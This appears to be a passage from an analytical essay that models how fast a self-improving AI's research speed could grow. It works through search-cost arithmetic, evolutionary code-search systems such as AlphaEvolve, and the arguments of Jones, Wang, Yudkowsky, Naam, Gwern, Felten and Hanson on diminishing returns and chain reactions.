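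Weitzman counts useful ideas, while Kortum keeps only the best. Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation is discussed above, combined the two approaches in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022). The paper treats every combination of ingredients as a recipe whose quality is an independent random draw. Each ingredient is either in or out, so N ingredients make 2^N recipes. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes, and a twenty-first doubles that.

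With an exponential tail, the quality of the best of K recipes grows in proportion to the logarithm of K. Since K is 2^N, where N is the number of ingredients, that logarithm is proportional to N. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, the quality of the best recipe does too, so productivity grows exponentially even without a power-law tail. Jones finds that a normal distribution also gives exponential growth, at half the rate. But growth is faster than exponential with a lognormal distribution, whose tail is somewhat thicker than the exponential's, and only linear with a Gompertz distribution, whose tail is thinner than the normal's.

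This differs from the earlier case, where an exponential tail gave logarithmic growth, because each unit of research work there produced only one draw. Here, a unit of work evaluates one ingredient and gives the quality of every recipe that the ingredient makes possible. If recipe quality is research speed and each ingredient takes the same amount of work to evaluate, an exponential tail gives r = 1 and exponential growth, while a normal distribution gives r = 0.5 and linear growth.

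The main difficulty is that nobody may be able to evaluate so many recipes. If quality follows a standard normal distribution, finding a recipe with quality above 1 takes about six tries on average, but finding one above 5 takes more than three million. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that progress in Jones's model would slow if each try used real resources, because resources can grow exponentially but the number of tries has to grow faster. Jones replies that researchers may need time only for the truly good ideas and can discard absurd ones quickly. Strong chess players similarly find good moves without examining every line of play. The reply is plausible, but it makes the growth result depend on a very good filter that uses almost no resources.

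Jones also tests the model against patents. With a thin tail, the typical record is only slightly better than the last, so steady growth requires more and more records. The United States granted 390,000 patents in 2019, including 186,000 to domestic inventors, far above Kortum's figure of 40,000. Changes in patent law could explain part of the rise, but patenting had already grown in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990. Jones considers the evidence more consistent with thin tails and many combinations, but acknowledges that none of the measures of innovation is perfect. The patent counts can't show whether AI designs follow the same distribution.

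### Searching near a good design

All these derivations treat draws as independent. Jones leaves open what happens if recipes that share many ingredients have similar quality, as they often do in practice. A small change to a good program usually produces another fairly good program, whereas a program written at random usually doesn't run at all, so searching near the current best takes much less effort than starting afresh.

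Consider a design with twenty yes-or-no choices, each of which is right or wrong regardless of the others. There are about a million possible designs and only one is perfect, so independent draws would need about a million tries on average to find it. A local search starts with a design that has ten choices right, changes one choice at random and keeps the change if it helps. At first, half the possible changes help, so the first step takes two tries on average. When only one choice is still wrong, one change in twenty helps, so the last step takes twenty tries on average. All ten steps together take about 59 tries on average.

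The cost still rises, but only tenfold from the first step to the last. This saving depends entirely on the choices being independent. If two choices help only when both change, changing any one choice may make the design worse even though a better design exists. A search that accepts only improvements is then stuck at a local optimum. If it tries changing choices in combination, it has 190 pairs or 1,140 triples to test instead of 20 single changes. The cost curve of a local search can therefore stay flat for a long stretch, then jump when no single change improves the design.

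### Wang's simulation

In the examples so far, the search improves a design, while the search method stays the same. In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018), the computer scientist Wenyi Wang studied a case where the design being improved is itself the search method. Wang starts with a finite set of programs that each generate other programs. The system runs its current program, which generates a possible successor at random according to its own fixed probabilities. If the successor has a better score, it becomes the current program. Otherwise the current program generates another.

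A program's score is the expected number of proposals it needs to reach a target program, the best in the set, so lower scores are better. In Wang's smallest example, which has four programs, one proposes the target three times in four and so needs 4/3 proposals on average. Another chooses evenly among all four and needs 8/3, because it sometimes finds the target directly and sometimes finds the first program, a better searcher, before reaching the target.

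For the simulation, Wang generated ten sets of programs at each size, doubling from 2 up to 2^20 (about a million). The starting program chose uniformly from the whole set. Each of the others could propose only a random subset of between 10 and 100 programs, with random weights. The expected number of proposals grew roughly logarithmically with the size of the set, so each doubling added a roughly constant number of proposals. In 100 runs on one of the largest sets, every run reached the target.

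With independent draws, doubling the number of programs would double the expected work. In the runs on the largest set, the rank of the current program also improved roughly exponentially with the number of proposals, until some runs reached the target. Each halving of the number of better programs therefore took roughly the same amount of work, whereas with independent draws each halving would have taken twice as much work as the one before.

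The result depends on an unrealistically good score. Computing it requires knowing the target and every program's proposal probabilities. Wang acknowledges that this takes longer than trying every program to find the best one, and the run time excludes that work. The simulated networks also contain short routes to the target, which the system can find by using the score. A program can propose 55 others on average, so four generations could in principle reach about nine million programs, nine times as many as the largest set contains.

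Wang also assumes that a program's proposals depend on nothing that happened before it became current, so the system can't learn from earlier failed attempts. This Markov assumption simplifies the calculation but could make the search less efficient than a real one. But real systems don't have the exact score used in the simulation, and Wang leaves biased, noisy and inconsistent scores to further work. The simulation shows that self-improvement can be efficient if the system is given good guidance, but it doesn't measure the resources needed to produce that guidance.

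### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a practical example of this general kind of search. It uses large language models to propose changes to programs and keeps the changes that score well. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a population of programs that improves through variation and selection. The user writes a description of the problem, an initial program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and returns a score. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the initial program is typically a simple, unoptimised solution.

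In each round, the system puts programs from a database into a prompt, and a language model writes a modification. The evaluator then runs the new program and scores it. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system adds only correct programs with top scores to the database, where they can serve as parents in later rounds.

A search that always modified the single best program would easily get stuck. To avoid this, AlphaEvolve can maintain several populations, called islands, or use a method called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each type, for instance of each length. Either way, the search can keep a program that scores worse but works differently, and later changes to it may produce a better one.

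*LLM Genetic Feature Engineering* (2026) controls the same trade-off with a temperature T. Its system selects a parent with probability proportional to e^(score/T), once the scores are on a suitable scale. If two programs' scores differ by one unit, the better program is 2.7 times as likely to be selected at T = 1 and about 55 times as likely at T = 0.25. Lowering T therefore shifts the search from exploration towards refining the current best programs.

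The evaluator replaces Wang's exact score with one a computer can calculate, but the new score measures a different property, which is how well a program does its task now. That may not be a good guide to whether the program is a good starting point for further changes. In the basic design, the language model also stays the same, so the search improves only the program. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes two later systems, EvoTune and TTT-Discover, that update the language model with what the search has found.

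Other groups have built similar open-source systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, which matched or surpassed AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) is one of the works that now study these systems as a group. The best procedure seems to depend on the problem, since *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* cites a comparison of many such systems that found none was best for every problem.

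The number of proposals also understates the cost of a step. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which goals would guide the system toward valid solutions. If an AI system took over the whole search, it would have to do that work too, and the work would count toward the cost of a step.

### What the scores reveal about the distribution

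These systems provide good evidence against independent draws. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares the two kinds of search on programs that divide the capacity of a mobile network. Every run used 64 proposals from the same language model. When the model answered the same prompt every time, the best score hardly improved after the first draws. When it drew 16 programs and then modified the better ones over twelve rounds of four proposals, scores kept improving.

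*X-evolve* (2025) explains why building on earlier programs helps and how it fails. New programs tend to score close to one of the programs they came from. Scores rise quickly at first, then more slowly, and many programs end up within a narrow range of scores. Because this group is so large, the system keeps selecting parents from it, and the search can get stuck. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the possibility that language models also steer programs toward familiar structures from their training data, which would restrict the search even without selection by score.

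The shape of the tail is much harder to establish. A score that rises quickly and then flattens could come from a bounded distribution, an exponential tail or a power law with α above 1. A single run also contains few useful data points, because only about five of 100 independent draws are expected to set a new record.

*LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) gives an example of an improvement curve that does not identify the distribution of designs being searched. Its system evolved programs that help planning software find optimal plans, with 100 iterations in each problem domain. Most of the improvement came in the first five. If the iterations were independent draws starting from the bottom of the distribution, the first five would provide about 84% of the expected gain from 100 for a uniform distribution, 44% for an exponential one and 18% for a power law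 with α = 2. The early gains therefore favour a bounded distribution if the draws were independent. However, in every domain except one, the best program appeared at iteration 50 or later, in two cases at iterations 90 and 99, whereas independent draws would put it in the second half only about half the time. These late finds suggest that the search was building on earlier programs, so the percentages cannot be used to identify the distribution's tail.

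Repeating the search helps, but *TurboEvolve* (2026) notes that results vary so much between runs that confirming an improvement is expensive. *Evolution or Illusion* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three search strategies on five tasks, varying the number of separate runs and the number of iterations per run. The best way to divide a budget between runs and iterations depended on the strategy, the task and the size of the budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty. A cost curve measured in one setting therefore may not hold for a search with a larger budget.

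Even a well-measured tail of task scores would need converting into research speed. The history of AI efficiency provides some broader evidence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, attributes most of the past decade's improvement in algorithmic efficiency to many incremental changes, with only a few breakthroughs. That fits poorly with independent draws from a power law with α near 1, where about one record in ten would be at least ten times better than the previous record. But it need not mean that the tail is thin, because improvements to AI systems can often be combined, whereas Kortum's and Jones's models use only the best draw. Ten separate gains of 10%, for example, together multiply efficiency by 2.6.

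## What extra intelligence does to the cost of the next step

In a search for better designs, how long a step takes depends on how rare those designs are and on the searcher, which every successful step changes. The novelist William Hertling describes an AI that runs on 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea takes ten hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour of checks that no other ability has got worse. Testing them one after another takes 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years.

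### Faster thinking, more copies and better search

A more capable system could finish that round sooner in three ways. If it ran everything twice as fast, the round would take about eight months. If it ran as ten copies, each with its own 10,000 computers, every copy could test 100 ideas and the round would take 50 days. If it could recognize 900 of the ideas as hopeless without testing them, the round would also take 50 days, with only the original computers.

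Each of these raises research speed, because the starting system would have needed 1.4 years for the same result. As long as the effects don't interfere with one another, they multiply:

research speed = thinking speed × (number of copies)^λ × search factor

The exponent λ measures parallel losses, as in Jones's equation. The search factor is the number of tries the starting system would need divided by the number the new system needs. A system that thinks twice as fast, runs as four copies with λ = 0.5 and needs two thirds as many tries has a research speed of 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6. The model could instead treat better search as a lower step cost, since the time per step depends only on the ratio of cost to speed. Counting it in both places would underestimate the time per step.

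A program that needs half the computation can run twice as fast or as two copies on the same hardware, and the extra speed is worth more whenever λ is below 1. But speed shortens only the thinking or computing part of a step. Yudkowsky contrasts mathematics, where little except thinking speed limits progress, with high-energy physics, where researchers wait for particle accelerators. He infers that thinking limits most fields, because most laboratories close overnight so that researchers can sleep, while nobody would leave an accelerator idle. That inference is reasonable for researchers who think at human speed, but if they thought a hundred times as fast, equipment could become the bottleneck in many more fields.

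Yudkowsky uses a 1999 chess game to gauge the value of extra copies. Garry Kasparov played against a World Team that chose its moves by majority vote, with about 5,000 voters on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have done alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky blames the loss on how people communicate. They can't copy a skill or a half-finished analysis from one head to another, though AI systems perhaps could. According to a later note in his report, Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum, which weakens the example. A vote on chess moves is also a poor guide to research, where a group can divide up the work. The game shows that λ can be very low, but λ for copies of an AI could be quite different.

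Better search can save far more. Kasparov stayed competitive with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue while examining about two moves a second, when the machine examined at least a hundred million times as many. The possible saving grows with the difficulty of the step. Perfect judgement of untested designs would cut the number of tests by a factor of 100 if one design in 100 is an improvement, and by a factor of a million if one in a million is. Real judgement is imperfect and also takes effort, so these are upper limits.

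A single improvement in search doesn't change the kind of growth. Suppose each step doubles thinking speed but the next step needs four times as many tries, so each step takes twice as long as the last. A one-off tenfold improvement in search makes all later steps ten times shorter, but they still double in length, and the fourth step after the improvement takes longer than the last step before it. If every step also halved the number of tries a given search needs, all steps would take the same time. Long-run growth therefore depends on whether better systems keep getting better at judging ideas.

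### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky asks the same question more generally. A system does cognitive work and invests it in larger, faster or better-designed minds, which then do more cognitive work. The return on that reinvestment could be so low that progress soon stalls, high enough to support steady exponential growth like that of the world economy, or high enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

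Historical returns on investment seem to vary widely. In chess, exponentially more computing power has produced a roughly linear rise in ratings. Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but the computing power of its chips doubled faster than the spending did. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concludes that each trend describes a different kind of investment, so they aren't competing evidence for a single law of returns. In the step model, each kind of investment has its own g and q.

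The chip example also shows what happens when the researchers themselves improve. In 2001, Yudkowsky asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart showed computing power growing at the same pace even after computers became a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the machines got better at improving them. This assumes that q equals g at every step. But human engineers, whose brains stayed the same, had been doubling computing power about every 18 months. Their numbers grew, so each doubling took more work than the last, but less than twice as much on the Intel figures. To keep the old pace with engineers who ran on the new chips, q would have to rise to 2 at about the time the machines took over. Yudkowsky considers that an unlikely coincidence, though he expects better algorithms to matter more than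 faster chips.

### Logarithmic returns

The pessimistic case rests on the size of search spaces. If each equal gain in performance takes ten times as much work as the one before, a system that has invested w units of work gets a return proportional to log(w). Yudkowsky, who rejects this view, presents the argument for it as the sequence log(w), log(w + log(w)), log(w + log(w + log(w))), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the terms are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing and the process appears to stop.

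The sequence stops because it adds only the latest return to the original 1,000 units and discards the earlier ones. Research accumulates, so the returns should be added up over time. If W is the total work invested and the system does log W units of work per period, then

dW/dt = log W

The total now rises by 6.9 units in the first period and by slightly more in each period after that. After 1,000 periods it is about 9,400, compared with 7,900 if the system had kept working at its original rate. In the long run, W grows like T log T, where T is the elapsed time, so growth never stops and is slightly faster than linear.

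Even with the correction, the system's growth isn't explosive. Its research speed is log W, which rises only from 6.9 to 9.1 units per period over those 1,000 periods. To double its initial speed, the system would need a total of a million units, which would take about 78,000 periods. Research speed therefore grows roughly logarithmically, as it does when a random search draws from designs with an exponential tail.

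### The evidence from hominid evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence against such severely diminishing returns comes from the ancestors of modern humans. On the dates he uses, natural selection took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout, like a research team whose speed stays at 1, so the time taken is a rough measure of step cost. If each improvement had cost ten times as much as the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first.

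Three names from the fossil record needn't mark equal steps in intelligence. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection and adds two arguments that don't depend on the names. The first is about energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy and is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. If more thinking had brought little benefit, a mutation that made brains more efficient should have led to smaller brains that did the same work with less energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have stayed worth the energy it used.

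The second argument uses the mathematics of mutations. A mutation that raises its carrier's reproductive success by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. In a population of N, the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With a 3% advantage and a population of 100,000, the chance is 6% and the spread takes about 768 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance is 0.6% and the spread takes about 7,700. If later improvements to the brain had been much less useful than earlier ones, fewer of them would have spread, each would have taken longer, and the evolution of intelligence would nearly have stopped.

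Selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, though, as hominids came to compete more with their brains. A million years late in hominid evolution may therefore have contained much more selection than a million years early on, so the cost could have risen even though the intervals didn't lengthen. Yudkowsky accepts that this could explain why brain growth seems to speed up, but replies that the mutation arithmetic still makes sharply falling returns unlikely. He allows one exception. Small gains in intelligence may have brought outsized advantages in attracting mates, in which case they would have spread quickly without much improving anyone's ability to solve problems.

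People may also have pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees because they crossed a threshold, such as becoming able to pass on knowledge through language. Such a threshold brings its gain only once. Yudkowsky doubts that all such thresholds have already been crossed, since AI systems might exchange whole skills or rewrite their own code. This is plausible, but we still can't use any part of the difference between chimpanzees and humans that came from a past threshold to predict the next step.

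A more basic objection is that evolution and AI research work on different variables, so the cost of the next improvement needn't change in the same way in both. Natural selection altered genes and favored whatever left more offspring, and larger brains required more energy and made births more difficult. AI researchers use computing power and time to alter code, data and training methods, with the aim of improving skill at particular tasks.

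Yudkowsky argues that engineers should find every stage easier than evolution did, because they can plan ahead. Evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times because half a wheel is useless, while an engineer can imagine the whole wheel before building any of it. But even if every stage costs engineers less than it cost evolution, their costs can still rise quickly from one stage to the next. Suppose two successive stages cost evolution 100 units and 60 units, and cost engineers 1 unit and 10 units. Engineers' costs are lower at both stages, but they rise tenfold while evolution's fall.

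Yudkowsky discusses a similar case, in which engineers need eighty years to match *Homo erectus* and another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*. He says this would astonish him, because human and chimpanzee brains share most of their structure and nothing suggests that engineers would find the last part so hard. His judgement about which cost curves are likely assumes that AI passes through stages like those of evolution. AI systems mastered chess long before they could walk well over rough ground, so the order has already been very different from evolution's.

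The fossil record is good evidence against a universal law that each gain in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last, but it is much too coarse to give a value of q for AI research.

### Naam's N² argument

The writer Ramez Naam made a more exact case for slow growth in two posts from 2014. He starts from computational chemistry, which remains difficult even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take four times as much computation for a problem twice as large (N² growth). If designing intelligence is like that, Naam argues, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes both posts and replies to them in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

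The 70% comes from a square root. Suppose the team has intelligence 1 and does one unit of work per year, and an AI of intelligence N takes N² units to design. The AI of intelligence 2 does two units of work in a year, enough to design an AI of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is 70% of 2.

But the team needed four years to do the four units of work required to design the AI, while the calculation allows the AI only one year. In four years, the AI does eight units of work and can design a successor with an intelligence of √8, or 2.83, which is 41% more than its own. Naam's second post defines intelligence so that an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2, which is consistent with the four-year figure and inconsistent with the 70%.

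Naam's conclusion can still hold if each system has the same four years to design its successor from scratch. The next systems then have intelligences of 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and the series approaches 4 without passing it. At an intelligence of 4, a system needs the full four years just to design one as intelligent as itself. With eight years per system, the limit would be 8. The limit therefore depends on the time allowed, and it exists only because no system builds on its predecessor's work.

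If work accumulates instead, the AI of intelligence 2 starts with the four units of work that went into its own design. A system of intelligence 4 needs sixteen units, so twelve remain. If every small improvement takes effect at once, the AI completes those twelve units in four years. It then reaches intelligence 6 after another four years and 8 after four more. Under the same N² rule, growth is linear and has no ceiling.

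The calculation works for other exponents too. Suppose reaching level N takes N^p units of work in total, and a system at level N does N units per year. Each doubling of N then takes 2^p times as much work as the one before, so r = 1/p. The table starts with a system at level 1.

| Total work to reach level N | r | Growth of N | Level after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| N^0.5 | 2 | finite-time singularity at year 1 | none: past every finite level |
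| N | 1 | exponential | about 22,000 |
| N^1.5 | 0.67 | quadratic | 19 |
| N² | 0.5 | linear | 6 |
| N³ | 0.33 | square root of time | 2.8 |

Naam reported that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. The table supports this in the sense that growth is slower than exponential for every p above 1. Growth can still be fast, however. When p = 1.1, it follows the tenth power of time.

A toy model gives the same results in a form that makes the main assumption easier to see. It keeps accumulated research R separate from intelligence I. Research accumulates at a rate equal to I, and I is some function f of R:

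dR/dt = I, where I = f(R)

If f(R) = R, doubling research doubles intelligence, and growth is exponential. If f(R) is the square root of R, growth is linear, as in the N² case. If f(R) = log R, a system that starts with very little research is still below an intelligence of 17 after a million periods, and would take about 370 billion periods to reach 30. If f(R) = R^(1−ε), with ε between 0 and 1, growth is eventually slower than exponential, however small ε is.

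Even if an explosion requires research with no diminishing returns, it isn't necessarily very unlikely. That condition, f(R) = R, means that each fixed gain takes the same amount of research, but many software improvements give proportional gains. A change that makes a program 10% faster usually does so whether the program was slow or fast before. If each such change took the same amount of research, the model would have a finite-time singularity, as in Solomonoff's example. Whether "no diminishing returns" is an extreme case or a middle one depends on whether fixed or proportional gains seem the natural starting point.

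### Replies from Hertling and Gwern

Hertling wrote the example of the 1,000 ideas in reply to Naam, and agrees with him that an AI won't surpass human intelligence within days or weeks. Testing takes too long, and an AI that already fills 10,000 computers can't easily run many tests at once. But Hertling expects cheaper hardware to have a large effect over two decades. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the same AI needs only 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. Ten thousand computers could then run thousands of copies of the AI, or one copy at thousands of times the speed.

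This reply doesn't require a low p. In the N² case, intelligence rises by a fixed amount per year only because computing power is fixed. If computing power doubles every 18 months and every extra copy is fully useful, intelligence soon doubles every 18 months too. With λ = 0.5, it doubles every three years. Naam acknowledged that his graphs left out such hardware growth. The reply depends on hardware continuing to improve. It also works better for extra copies than for extra speed because, as Yudkowsky notes, the speed of individual processors had largely stopped rising by 2004.

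Gwern also objects to the assumption of fixed resources, since a capable system could obtain thousands or millions of times as much computing power. Another objection is that formulas like N² describe only how the required computation grows with problem size and leave out constant factors. Well-optimised code on specialised hardware can be orders of magnitude faster than a careless implementation of the same method.

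Both points are correct, but they bring progress forward without changing p. In the N² case, a thousand times as much computing power makes the line a thousand times steeper but still straight. If the total cost rises as e^N, which Naam considered quite possible, a thousandfold increase in work adds only about seven to N. A one-off gain of that size can't sustain an explosion, though it may be all that matters to someone asking whether AI will soon overtake people.

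Gwern's point about approximation is more damaging to Naam's argument. The exponential growth in computation applies to finding perfect answers in the worst case, but most practical work needs good answers in ordinary cases. The standard example of a hard problem is finding the shortest route through a set of cities, where the computation needed to guarantee the best answer can grow exponentially. Researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, and for 1.9 million cities they have found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Naam used protein folding as an example of a hard problem, and Gwern points to AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating all the physics.

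Approximation can change p itself, because it replaces the problem with one that takes less computation. This doesn't imply that p is below 1 for designing AI systems. But Naam took his exponent from an analogy with chemistry, and the analogy fails because N measures different things in the two cases. In chemistry it is the size of a molecule or a similar system, while in his argument it is a level of intelligence, and there is no reason the same power should apply to both.

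### Felten's chess argument

The computer scientist Ed Felten used chess as a different analogy in a January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Chess programs' Elo ratings had risen almost linearly for more than thirty years, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms had both grown exponentially. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence brought only linear gains in its performance as a designer.

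In that case, intelligence I would rise at a rate proportional to log I, so over time T it would grow like T log T, which Felten calls barely more than linear. He finds such diminishing returns very plausible but doesn't claim to know that machine design has them. He wants to show that Good's "unquestionably" needs an argument.

This is the equation for logarithmic returns again, with intelligence in place of total work invested. The machine's research speed is its performance as a designer, log I, which grows only like the logarithm of time. So progress in Felten's scenario, measured by research speed, is even slower than his description suggests.

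The weak point in Felten's argument is its use of Elo, which is the logarithm of playing strength. Every 100 points multiply the odds of winning by about 1.8, so a straight line in Elo is an exponential curve in strength. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that each doubling of computing power adds 60 points. Elo then rises with the logarithm of computing power, but each doubling multiplies strength by 1.41, so strength rises with the square root of computing power.

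If design ability resembles strength instead of Elo, intelligence (I) rises at a rate proportional to √I, so it grows quadratically. If each doubling of computing power adds 120 Elo points, strength is proportional to computing power and growth is exponential. At 180 points, intelligence reaches a singularity in finite time. Elo rises in a straight line in all three cases, so a straight line doesn't show that self-improvement would be slow.

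### What survives a change of scale

The choice of scale, such as Elo or strength, can change whether growth is linear or exponential and whether returns are diminishing, but not how programs rank or the date on which one first beats a given champion.

A finite-time singularity usually remains when capability is measured on a different scale. Suppose a measure of capability reaches 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 years, 1,000 after 0.999 years, and so on. Its base-10 logarithm is 1, 2 and 3 at those times, so the logarithm also passes every finite level before the end of the year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls two measures similar if each grows without bound whenever the other does. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other has one at the same time.

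Some measures of AI progress differ in this respect. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake. As the share of correct answers rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, mistakes become ten times rarer at each step. If the share reaches 100%, the time between mistakes becomes infinite, although nothing impossible has happened. The essay compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics, which disappears when better coordinates are chosen.

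It applies the same caution to the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI systems fail at it too often. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on that kind of task but might still learn slowly or lack creativity. Computational efficiency has a similar problem, because even unlimited computing power might not help much with work whose quality no program can score.

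Naam's second post defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research, so in effect he measures it by research speed. His exponent therefore has a definite meaning, though the evidence for it is weak. Felten's argument would need a conversion from general intelligence to research speed. To find one, researchers would have to give the same research problem to systems of different ability and record how long each takes to solve it.

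## Large insights, small insights and chain reactions

In the step model, an improvement can be any size, so research speed could double through one large insight or through ten small ones. In a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about which is more likely. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

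### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

In his November 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky describes ways steady effort can produce sudden progress. In a cascade, one improvement makes a different one possible. Farming led to regular trade, for instance, which led to debt records and so to writing. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. In the step model, a cascade adds steps that weren't available before, and an insight reduces the work needed for many later steps at once.

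A cycle is a repeatable process whose output becomes its input. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports ground in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of further splits each split causes. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. With the 57th in place, the team withdrew the last control rod in stages. The radiation rose and levelled off after each stage until the final one brought k to 1.0006, and the radiation then doubled every two minutes.

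The same arithmetic applies to insights that lead to further insights. If k is 0.9, one initial insight leads to 0.9 more on average, then 0.81, then 0.73, and so on, for a total of ten. If k is 1.01, the number of insights per generation doubles about every 70 generations. Values of k such as 0.9994 and 1.0006 are hard to tell apart at first, because after 100 generations the number has fallen or risen by only 6%. After 10,000 generations, it has fallen to 0.25% of its starting value or grown 400-fold.

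*Why AI may not foom* objects that we can't infer the time scale of AI self-improvement from the pile. With k at 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations. The reaction in Fermi's pile doubled in two minutes because each generation lasted about a tenth of a second. If each generation of insights took a month, doubling would take 96 years at the same k. The growth rate is ln k divided by the generation time, so k alone doesn't determine it.

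A constant k above 1 gives only exponential growth. Growth is faster than exponential only if k rises or the generations get shorter. In Fermi's pile, k depended on the uranium, the graphite and the control rods, and hardly at all on how many neutrons were present. But an AI system's improvements change the system that looks for the next ones, so k could change as they accumulate. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a pile in which k does depend on the number of neutrons. If a 16,000-fold rise in neutrons had itself pushed k from 1.0006 to 1.02, the radiation would then have doubled in under four seconds, even with generations of the same length. That might have been too fast for anyone to intervene.

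Yudkowsky acknowledges that the analogy is inexact. One neutron is much like another, but nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He suggests that if improvements trigger others regularly enough, we can still ask about their average multiplication factor. A commenter on the post points out that Fermi used a precise theory to predict the critical layer, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI research.

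Yudkowsky's example of weak recursion is an optimizing compiler that works on its own code. Suppose it speeds itself up by 20% and uses the extra speed to search for more optimizations. If its gains are proportional to the amount of search, each gain is 0.2 times the previous one, so k is 0.2. The total speedup rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and levels off at 25%. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, was more ambitious. It used rules of thumb to solve problems and could rewrite those rules, including the rules for rewriting rules. It won a war-game tournament but eventually ran out of useful changes, even with Lenat's help.

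### Hanson's reply

Hanson's main counterexample is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. By 1968, his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that useful tools require "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

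Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because a mouse helps with only part of the work of designing computers and people have to do the rest. *Why AI may not foom* agrees and gives the example of a programmer who spends 5% of the working day looking through code. A tool that made this instantaneous would save only 5% of the day. An insight can double research speed only if it affects at least half of the research time, which is a good reason to expect most insights to be small.

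Engelbart is a single case, and his team's tools did none of the research. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson argues more broadly that innovation looks smooth on the largest scales because it consists mostly of many small, fairly independent advances, so even a rare large one barely moves the total. But he makes an exception for changes in the process of innovation itself, which have been very uneven, with at least four huge ones so far. AI that does research would be a change of this kind, so the argument from smoothness is better evidence about the improvements such an AI would find than about the effect of its arrival.

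*Why AI may not foom* also objects that a chain of insights doesn't have to die out when k is below 1. An AI that runs out of insights can fall back on a slower, more exhaustive search. Suppose this search finds one new insight per month and k is 0.9. Each of these insights starts a series that averages ten, including the first, so progress settles at ten insights per month. With k at 0.99, it settles at a hundred. Fermi's pile levelled off in the same way before the last stage, because some uranium atoms split spontaneously and kept starting new chains. When k is below 1, the chains therefore multiply the results of the slow search, and long-run growth depends on whether that search also gets faster.

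### One large step or ten small ones

Step size matters less for the average path than for its timing. Suppose a step that doubles research speed takes a year of research on average and is equally likely to succeed at any moment. The same year of research could instead go into ten steps of about 7% each, which together also double the speed. The ten small steps take nine months on average instead of twelve, because each gain speeds up the search for the next.

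The difference in predictability is much greater. In 80% of cases, the single large step comes between five and a half weeks and 2.3 years after the start, while the ten small steps finish between five and a half and thirteen months after it. With a single step, research speed also stays constant until the day it doubles, so an observer gets no warning.

This variation averages out over a long series of equal steps. Ten one-year doublings take ten years on average, with a standard deviation of about three years. The variation doesn't average out when steps get shorter, because the first few take up most of the total time. The series of constant-cost doublings, for example, would take two years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.15 years. Luck in the first steps could bring such an explosion forward or delay it by a large fraction of the expected time.

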